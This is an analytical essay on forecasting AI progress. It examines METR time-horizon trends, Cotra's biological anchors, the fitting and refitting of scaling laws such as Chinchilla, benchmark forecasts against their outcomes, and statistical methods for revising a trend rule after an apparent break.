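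For a fair test, Anthropic would have to keep the index fixed. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the AECI from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that all the older scores had shifted slightly. Someone would also need to record the October 2025 break, the list of benchmarks and the method of dating models before new results arrive. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but a second analysis of the same models would not be a new test.

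The test also matters outside forecasting because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company said the speed-up was below that level. METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and Rodriguez reports that the company has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed the threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

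### Benchmark tasks and real work

A trend rule can forecast a benchmark correctly and still mislead people about what AI can do at work. In November 2026, Naam compared time-horizon forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Google's models could handle research tasks that take people about 9 minutes, at an 80% success rate. The figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

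This objection is about what the trend forecasts, not how well the curve fits. METR's trend could double every four months as predicted while the real tasks that models can complete remained far shorter. METR times people who have little background knowledge of a task, and a specialist who knows the project may finish it much faster. Naam says people expected this to create a gap of up to tenfold, so a 33-fold gap exceeds that. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

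A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given ability by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend. If that continued, the forecasts would be wrong about both the level of useful ability and how fast it grows.

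Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for that claim, and OpenAI updated its method between its September and November reports. Researchers may also start giving an AI harder problems once it can do the easy ones, in which case its success rate at a given task length could stay flat even though its ability has risen. METR avoids this by giving successive models largely the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than real work. A better comparison would follow a fixed sample of real tasks over time.

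Benchmarks can also understate progress. As Rodriguez notes, METR has observed that AI's math scores have not started rising much faster, even while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Naam's data are strong evidence that a 40-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a week of someone's job, but much weaker evidence about whether the benchmark trend will continue.

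### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors forecast AI from its inputs instead of extending a measure of ability. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match people, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and then projected when developers could afford that much. The resulting forecasts for artificial general intelligence centred on the 2050s. It is too early to test that date, but the report's forecasts about inputs are now old enough to check.

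Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors report with data gathered by Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, but left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error by far was on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Crox's figure was 200%.

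Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. The forecast would therefore understate the effective computation available by a factor of about 65, even if every other input were correct.

Cotra's main source for this input was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match the 2012 image-recognition model AlexNet. From only six data points, they found that the requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for advanced AI, reasoning that researchers could improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a broad set of abilities. The argument was plausible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers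 had already found most of the simple gains.

Cotra had warned that this input had received the least research of the model's four main parts. That warning was more useful than a single error band on the final date, because it showed later forecasters which input to check. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. But that effect had barely begun, and the new version still underestimated algorithmic progress, the largest known error.

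## Do scaling laws and benchmark forecasts hold on models left out of the fit?

Scaling laws, like the biological-anchors report, forecast AI from its inputs. They are easier to test than trends over time, because researchers can train larger models and check whether the law predicted their results. In several such tests, the law that best fitted the smaller models did not best predict the larger ones. Forecasts of benchmark scores also have a mixed record. For the end of 2025, a published rule and a large survey both overestimated the best score on a leading coding test by six or seven percentage points, and the survey underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

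### Where analysts adjust a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. The best-known law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the other two terms are power laws that shrink as N and D grow. The analyst trains a range of models and picks the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit their losses.

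Developers use scaling laws to split a computing budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model ten times as large needs about 5.5 times as much data, but Hoffmann and colleagues later put the figure at about ten times. Researchers have since traced much of this disagreement to differences in training settings and in which parameters each team counted.

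*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that few gave enough detail for anyone to check such choices. Forty-five of the papers quantified a law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the models' scores or the trained models. Some teams had dropped their smallest models, early results or outliers before fitting. Most of the papers did not validate their law in any meaningful way.

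Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs to see how much the choices matter. Removing the largest models greatly changed the estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. They also left out runs near the usual ratio of 20. When they kept only runs with ratios of 18 or less, the fitted law put the best ratio for large models below 18, and when they kept only runs with ratios of 22 or more, it put it above 22. An analyst who firmly believed the best ratio was above 20, or below it, and trained models only on that side could therefore find apparent support for that belief. The choice of error measure usually mattered less than the choice of runs.

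### The Chinchilla refit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters in three ways. The first two gave about 20, the ratio they used to train their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. The third, the published formula above, implied about 70.

To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula to 240 of them. The new fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. It also matched the data much better than the published fit did, with or without the five excluded points.

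The published error bands were also implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had put one key exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a band this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that the team's software had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop too early. This also happened each time the software refitted the law to estimate the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published law worse still, raising the predicted effect of limited data by about 13% for a typical large dataset.

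The two versions of the law predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original numbers (before rounding) give a loss of 1.92, and the refitted ones give 1.97. The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, even though the recommended ratios differ more than threefold.

The refit was made after seeing the data, but it has unusually good support because it corrects an error that the original team confirmed. Its agreement with the other two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since all three used many of the same training runs. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and found that the original guidance on model size and data still held.

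The search's starting point can also hide an error like this one. When Li and colleagues started the optimiser at Hoffmann and colleagues' published numbers, it returned almost the same law, even though a search from thousands of other starting points found a better fit.

### Similar fits, different extrapolations

Even a correctly fitted law can extrapolate badly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge laws by their extrapolation error, measured at scales beyond those used for fitting. They trained an image-recognition model and fitted its error rate as a floor plus a power law in the number of training examples, using results up to 500 million examples. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a slow decline towards a low floor looks much like a faster decline towards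 a higher one.

The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, which means that doubling the data cuts the error above the floor by 15%. But an exponent of −0.40, which means a 24% cut, gave the best predictions between one and two billion examples. A forecaster with only the first 500 million examples would not have known to choose −0.40.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a more flexible scaling law, with an extra parameter that lets the curve start flat before it becomes a power law. The standard law is the special case where this parameter is zero. They compared the new law with three older ones on 92 tasks in image recognition, translation and language, fitting each law to the first half of the data range and scoring it on the second half. The new law generally extrapolated best, but the test extended only to twice the scale used for fitting, and developers often extrapolate much further.

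Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked at a longer extrapolation, to 300 times the largest training computation in the data. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in the usual way, and searched for other values of its five parameters that fitted at least as well. At the larger scale, the most pessimistic of these fits predicted that reaching a given loss would take 14 times as much computation as the most optimistic in one dataset and 146 times as much in another, with the other two datasets in between.

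Poor optimisation explains part of this range. The usual method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so many other fits could match it. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that is guaranteed to come as close to the best fit as the user wants, but the ambiguity remains. In simulated data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error disagreed by a factor of 75.

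These factors look worse than the corresponding errors in loss because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, cutting the part of the loss above its floor by 10% takes about 1.8 times the computation. A law can therefore predict a large model's loss fairly well but badly misjudge how much computation a given loss will require. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability usually depend on that computation estimate.

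In a 2026 comparison, one change to a scaling law improved its predictions and another made them worse. *Skaling* (2026) adds a term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that lets the effects of model size and data interact, as they do in Kaplan and colleagues' older law. The table shows how well each law, fitted to a limited selection of training runs, predicted the held-out runs furthest from that selection.

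| Law | R² on the runs used for fitting | Error on the furthest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' formula | 0.954 | 9.8 |
| With the interaction term | 0.995 | 1.6 |
| A further variant with the interaction term | 0.996 | 5.9 |

The interaction term improved the fit and the extrapolation. The further variant fitted very slightly better, but its error on the furthest runs was almost four times as large. When *Skaling* fitted to a fuller set of runs, the interaction term cut the error on larger models by about two-thirds but hardly changed it on the furthest runs. The benefit of a change can therefore depend on the data available and how far the forecast extrapolates.

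### From loss to test scores

Most people who forecast AI care about what a model can do, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 language tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

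The trend on a task can also depend on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and three showed clearly different trends between the teams. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's scores followed a clean curve, while those of the other team, which had offered fewer answer choices, rose and fell. The text used to measure loss can matter too. On one reading test, switching that text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

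The 39% figure measures how well a simple curve fits, not how often it forecasts correctly, and it comes from the tasks and models that one earlier study chose. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes more encouraging work, in which models with the same loss and training data had similar abilities even when their size, architecture and training settings differed. This is useful to a developer planning a larger version of its own model, but outsiders comparing several companies' models can't rely on it, because the training data differ and are usually secret.

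### A benchmark forecast for the start of 2026

Forecasters can avoid the problem of measuring loss by predicting benchmark scores directly. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-curve as models improve. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, who found that scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve. At that stage nearly every model scores close to zero, so the data contain little information about when the rise will begin or how steep it will be.

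*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting rules in an expanding-window test on 38 language models before using one to make public forecasts. The rules started from either a model's release date or its training computation. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

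They then chose a two-step rule for their forecasts. The first step extends the trend in Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The second converts the predicted rating into a benchmark score. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass.

The score on such a benchmark depends partly on the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast two SWE-bench Verified scores for the start of 2026, one for a basic setup and one for the best setup anyone had built.

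| Setup | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% | About 76% |
| Best available | 87% | 80.9% |

The first outcome comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which tests models with a minimal, single-tool setup. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, each scored 76.4%. The test only roughly matches the forecast's basic setup, which assumed that models would use no extra computation while answering. By late 2025 the leading models had this extra computation built in, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for it.

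The forecast for the best setup was much closer, but the rule predicted that a better setup would add 33 points, and the actual gain was less than five. The expanding-window test could not have revealed this error, because it used general language benchmarks that do not test models as agents.

### Ceilings and retired benchmarks

Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be levelling off at the time. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found that 59.4% of them (about 82) had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

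A forecaster could have used this to justify adding a ceiling to the rule. An S-curve levelling off at 84% would have fitted the recent scores well, and the flawed problems would have plausibly explained the ceiling. But by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in Vals AI's tests. It failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

It is unclear how much of this rise came from better programming ability. OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. In February it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from training that was missing from the task description. A forecast of 97% would have been right about the score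 but might have overstated the improvement in ability.

Benchmarks also change while in use. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported a major upgrade to its *SWE-bench Verified* test software and token limits, which raised scores significantly. It retested key models and now shows only the new results by default. A forecast made before the upgrade could look too low as a result, as with METR's enlarged task set. The choice of setup can affect scores just as much. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with Vals AI's minimal setup but about 76% with two more elaborate ones.

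Each of these changes lets a forecaster redefine the target after seeing the result. They can blame flawed problems if their forecast was too high, or leaked answers or a better setup if it was too low. These explanations may be partly true, which makes them hard to reject. Switching to a new benchmark avoids the old ceiling, but it discards the rule's track record and usually means forecasting from the flat early part of an S-curve again.

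Indices such as the ECI reduce this problem by combining old and new benchmarks on one scale. But Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A forecaster who used those estimates would tend to predict that models will master a new benchmark later than they actually do.

### What 421 forecasters expected for 2025

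People can also forecast benchmark scores by judgement. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the median answers from 421 people with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 represents human expert performance.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Outcome |
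|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A baseline that assumed scores would stay where they were after o3's announcement would have missed by 30 points. The forecasters therefore had real skill, although this baseline is easy to beat in a year of fast progress.

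Forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench. Based on the reasons some gave, Epoch AI suspects that many expected the benchmark to be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. A simple trend rule would have left out both considerations, and might have done better here for that reason.

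The survey was an imperfect prospective test. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the median mixes forecasts based on different information. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The outcomes were uncertain too. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks and came from Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger model might have scored higher.

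The forecasters did worse on revenue than on most of the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, since revenue actually grew almost fivefold from that figure.

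On SWE-bench Verified, the survey forecast a score of 88% for the best setup, and the rule used by Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87%, so judgement and a formal rule had nearly the same error. Whether they beat a baseline that assumes no progress depends on how error is measured. In percentage points, both beat it, since the survey missed by 7 points, the rule by 6 and the baseline by 9. Error can also be measured by the share of problems that models would still fail. The survey underestimated that share by a factor of 1.6 and the rule by a factor of 1.5, while the baseline overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. On that measure, the survey did worse than the baseline and the rule roughly tied with it.

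## How should a forecaster change a rule when there are few data?

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed usually has to make the next forecast before anyone can test the suspicion. Even for forecasts a year ahead, it takes several new models to tell a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one. Keeping the old rule until then can lead to large errors if the trend really has changed. It is often reasonable to change a rule early, provided that forecasters make only part of the change at first and say in advance what evidence would make them reverse it.

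### What waiting costs

If the doubling time has really fallen from seven months to four, the old rule's forecasts will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 6 after two.

Refitting the old rule to new data helps less than one might expect. Suppose one frontier model comes out each quarter, and time horizons double every seven months for six years, then every four months for a year. A straight line fitted to all 28 models still gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, because 24 of them followed the old trend.

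Changing a rule too little can make a forecast too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would be able to finish 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, which was only about a quarter of a doubling above the long-run trend. Switching fully to a four-month doubling time would have given about 45 hours. Cotra put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours, but by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a work week long. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

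### A new trend from one or two observations

Economists have long adjusted their models' forecasts after a large miss, and some called this "con adjustments". Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, give a procedure for doing it. After one large miss, the forecaster restarts the forecast from the latest observation but keeps the old slope. If the next forecast also misses by a lot in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a new trend explains both misses.

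The second observation matters because the size of the second miss depends on the kind of break. Suppose the unadjusted old trend misses the first observation by e.

| What happened | Old trend's next miss |
|---|---|
| A one-off outlier or measurement error | 0 |
| A permanent jump in level | e |
| A new trend whose effect gradually slows | 1.6e |
| A new linear trend | 2e |

Castle and colleagues tried the procedure on UK consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, when annual inflation rose to over 9% and then fell. They found four changes of trend, and their forecasts had only seven large misses. After the third change, they estimated the trend from a single observation and used it to forecast the price level for the next 16 months, with a typical error of about 0.5%.

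Castle and colleagues ran these backtests already knowing what inflation had done. They used a straight new trend for one break and a slowing trend for the other three, and dated the second break partly by looking at the chart. Their one small check on later data used prices from April to August 2024, which became available after they had finished an earlier paper on the subject. The last trend forecast those prices with a typical error of 0.4%.

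The method works so quickly only when the break is large compared with the noise. In simulations with 80 earlier observations, one new observation was enough to detect the break over 90% of the time if growth per period had changed by at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. If the change was half as large, two new observations were needed. When there was no break, using a new linear trend made the forecasts slightly worse, most of all when the forecaster had estimated the trend from one observation.

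AI trends are much noisier than the UK data, relative to the changes people care about. The first UK miss was 0.7%, three and a half times the usual noise of 0.2%. In AI, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four adds 0.32 doublings a quarter. If each model's measured horizon is typically half a doubling off the trend, that change is only 0.64 times the noise. Even a forecaster who knew the old trend and the date of the break exactly would need about five quarterly models for a 90% chance of detecting the change at the 1% level. If the noise were a full doubling, they would need about eight. One surprising model is therefore a reason to start watching for a break, but not to extrapolate a new trend from that model.

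### Evidence other than a better fit

When there are few data points, a forecaster needs support from outside the series to justify changing a rule. One source is a mechanism that would explain the change, preferably one that somebody proposed before the trend seemed to bend. An explanation invented afterwards is weak support, and in finance, even predictors backed by published theories did not hold up better on later data.

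A useful mechanism also limits which changes a forecaster can make. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model time horizons as a product of training compute and better algorithms, and assume that spending on compute also improves the algorithms. They derive that growth in horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The model therefore predicts that horizons will grow more slowly if compute does, whereas a rule with a fixed seven-month doubling time predicts no slowdown.

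The same model gives little support to a four-month rule, because a switch from seven months to four would require compute to grow 75% faster. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that such help cannot sustain runaway progress without more compute. A forecaster who cites both compute growth and AI's help with research for the same change must explain how they fit together.

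A forecaster can also check whether a second series changed. OpenAI tracks its models on an internal version of the ECI. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that these models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, compared with a 90% speed-up at Anthropic. The periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any change, but it doesn't suggest that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

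OpenAI's data on real work look more favourable to the faster rule. *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. If the success rate falls with the logarithm of task length along the S-curve that METR uses, the two March figures determine the curve. Each doubling-time rule then gives a prediction for the October figures.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October, if horizons double every 7 months | October, if every 4 months | October, actual |
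|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 23% | 33% | 35% |

The four-month rule is closer in both rows. This comparison is a better test than another fit to METR's chart, because the tasks are different and neither rule came from these data. But it is still retrospective, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved.

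The result also depends on the success rate. The October curve is flatter than the March one, and extending both to 80% success gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. That growth is slower than even the seven-month rule predicts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same criticism of OpenAI's 80% horizon. The evidence therefore supports the change for tasks that AI completes about half the time, but counts against it for tasks that AI completes reliably.

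Predictions can also test a rival explanation of the bend, that the uneven difficulty of tasks alone produced it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so horizons should grow quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards. The figures Lee lists show the opposite. The best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every 6 months, and then to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every 3.4 months. Even the bottom of METR's interval for that last model, about 5 hours, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. Growth was faster after models passed the 2 to 30 minute range, so uneven difficulty can't explain the speed-up.

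### Does a trend last as long again as it already has?

A forecaster with no mechanism and no second series might fall back on Lindy's law, the default that Astral Codex Ten recommends for trends nobody understands. It assumes that the forecaster is looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

s / (T + s)

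The median remaining life is T, and the essay's 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 2/9. (The essay also says that a trend lasts as long again "on average", but under this formula the average is infinite.)

The law includes no rule for deciding when a trend began. Counting from the first GPT model in 2018 lowers the chance of a change within two years to 20%, while counting from a speed-up in early 2024 raises it to about 40%. Someone who adopts the four-month rule because growth changed in 2024 therefore has to accept that, by this default, the new trend is much more likely to change soon than the old one was. The law also can't be used to predict whether the next change will be up or down.

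The UK price data allow a rough test of Lindy's law. Castle and colleagues' models contain 14 break dates from 2010 to 2023, with 13 completed trends between them. If the law holds, about half of the trends that reach any given age should last at least as long again.

| Age reached | Trends that reached it | Trends that lasted as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 | 8 |
| 6 months | 8 | 5 |
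| 18 months | 5 | 0 |

Lindy's law works tolerably well for young trends and badly for old ones. None of the five oldest trends lasted as long again, which would have only about a 3% chance of happening if the law were true. Thirteen trends from one series are limited evidence, especially since software picked most of the dates after the fact. But they do suggest that trends in a particular field can have a typical lifespan, contrary to the assumption behind Lindy's law.

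Lindy's law assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment, which is its weakest assumption for anyone thinking of changing a rule. People usually reconsider a trend because the latest points look odd, and at such times a break is more likely than the law implies. The law is therefore a poor guide to whether growth has just changed, though it gives a reasonable starting guess about how long growth will continue.

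### Putting the change on record

Preregistration began as a way to stop researchers from adjusting a hypothesis to fit their results. Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed adapting it to predictive modelling, where analysts often make choices that depend on the data or reuse test data without noticing, and they offer a short template for recording decisions before the evaluation. A trend forecaster can likewise record every part of the new rule and the date of the test beforehand.

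The record also needs a deadline, because without one a forecaster can always say that the decisive result is still to come. Saks preregistered six results that would count against a method for correcting AI forecasts, and published a digital fingerprint of the file so that anyone could detect later edits. But none of the six had a deadline, a gap Saks admits.

A forecaster who has already made choices after seeing the data should publish every variant tried, including those that made the change look unnecessary. This is the best remedy, since preregistration can't undo those choices. The forecaster should also keep the old rule in the record. When the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compared the new forecasts with the old ones and put full automation of coding three to five years later, so readers could see how much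 of the new date came from the new model. Castle and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasting agencies could publish the adjusted forecast while keeping a record of the unadjusted one.

A forecaster can go further and report every defensible version of the analysis, including those nobody had tried before. ErnestScribbler did this for uncertainty in human task times and showed that it hardly affected the doubling time but changed the horizons considerably. Reporting the alternatives can also show that a change has weak support. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days (interval 162 to 223) for models since 2019 and 165 days (interval 129 to 211) for models since 2023. Publishing only the second figure would have hidden how much the two intervals overlapped.

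A forecaster can pad a list of alternative rules with versions that lead to the same conclusion, but ten variations on one assumption are not ten pieces of evidence. It is more informative to change one part of the rule at a time and report which changes reverse the conclusion.

### Changing part of the way

Averaging the old and new rules is often better than choosing between them. Suppose the forecaster gives the new rule a probability p of being right, and the two forecasts differ by G doublings. If the new rule gets weight w in the average, the expected squared error, apart from noise, is

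p(1 − w)²G² + (1 − p)w²G²

The expected squared error is smallest when w, the weight on the new rule, equals p, the probability that the new rule is right. Forecasts from the seven-month and four-month doubling rules differ by G = 1.29 doublings after a year. If p is 60%, the expected squared error is 0.99 for keeping the old rule, 0.66 for switching completely, and 0.40 for averaging the two forecasts with 60% of the weight on the new rule.

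The forecaster should average the growth rates, in doublings per month, rather than the doubling times. With a 60% weight on the faster rule, this gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. Averaging the doubling times would give 5.2 months.

Shrinkage is a similar idea for a slope that the forecaster has estimated from a few points. It moves the old slope only a fraction k of the way towards the new estimate:

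k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the new slope, and τ is the typical size of real changes in slope. Suppose τ is 0.05 doublings a month, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.2 months, and each model's horizon is typically half a doubling off the trend. If a fit to two quarterly models after a known break gives a four-month doubling time, k is 0.31 and the forecaster should use 5.7 months. If a fit to four models gives the same doubling time, k is 0.73 and the forecaster should use 4.5 months.

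Nobody knows τ for AI because the field has had so few clear breaks. The forecaster therefore has to pick a value and explain the choice. The formula assumes that the forecaster would have made the estimate whatever the data showed. If a surprisingly good model prompted the estimate, it is probably too high and needs more shrinkage.

Forecasters should also widen their intervals when they change a rule, because they are now unsure about the rule as well as the outcome. People tend to start out too confident. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI. On one question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

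### The Deflated Capability Forecast

Saks's self-published book *The Validation Crisis* offers a formula, the Deflated Capability Forecast, for widening forecast intervals. It uses the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), the probability that a rule's record is better than a lucky search would produce. For a forecast of when some ability will arrive, the formula keeps the early end of the interval fixed and makes the late end 2dw later, where w is the interval's half-width and d is 1 − DSR. The interval becomes 1 + d times as wide.

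Two more steps then adjust the interval. One widens it again if there is evidence that the search picked rules that did badly on new data. Saks had no such evidence for any forecast, so this step changed nothing. The other makes the interval about 20% wider and shifts it four months later to allow for regulation, because an ability can exist before companies are allowed to deploy it.

The preregistered prediction that the first step would widen Aschenbrenner's interval by a factor of 2.3 or more could not have come true, because d is at most 1 and so the step can at most double the width. Saks blamed overconfidence when the actual factor was 1.285. Working through the formula before fixing the threshold would have shown that the threshold was out of reach.

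The 1.285 figure is also much less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Aschenbrenner's forecast gave no interval, so Saks built one, 2025 to 2029, from the forecast's assumed growth rates and then corrected it. For past performance, Saks uses a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 12 years, the same number used in an invented example and for forecasts by Cotra and Davidson.

The number of rules tried matters even more. Nobody recorded this number for Aschenbrenner's forecast, but Saks estimates that it involved the equivalent of between 7 and 189 rules, and uses 36, roughly the geometric mean. With 7 rules, the same formula gives a widening factor of 1.03, which is almost no correction. With 189, it gives 1.66, which is a large one.

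The formula also treats the rules as independent of each other, and the yearly results as independent of each other. The correction is too large when the rules overlap and too small when the yearly results are correlated. Saks calls these parts of the method speculative.

Another drawback for AI forecasting is that the method only corrects towards later dates. That makes sense if forecasters search for rules that bring the date forward. But Cotra's biological anchors report underestimated algorithmic progress, so its interval needed more room on the early side. Averaging two named rules widens the interval in both directions and doesn't require a count of rules that nobody wrote down.

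### From seven months to four, step by step

Suppose a forecaster has used a seven-month doubling time and now thinks four months is right. Under the following plan, the forecaster adopts the new figure at once and tests it over the next year.

1. **Freeze both rules.** On January 1, 2027, the forecaster publishes the old rule, the new rule and all the variants tried, with the code. Over twelve months, the seven-month rule predicts 3.3-fold growth in time horizons and the four-month rule predicts 8-fold growth.

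2. **Fix the target and the data source.** The target is the 50% time horizon on the task set METR introduced in November 2026. A win for the four-month rule would not show that AI's judgement is improving as fast. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. If METR changes its tasks, the forecaster uses the new results only if METR has retested the old models.

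3. **Fix the model list.** The forecaster names five companies and compares the best public model from each on January 1, 2027 with the best from each a year later, using the geometric mean of their horizons. Models that companies use only internally don't count. METR warns that it may measure some models late or skip them, so the plan allows three extra months for results, after which a company with a missing model drops out of both averages.

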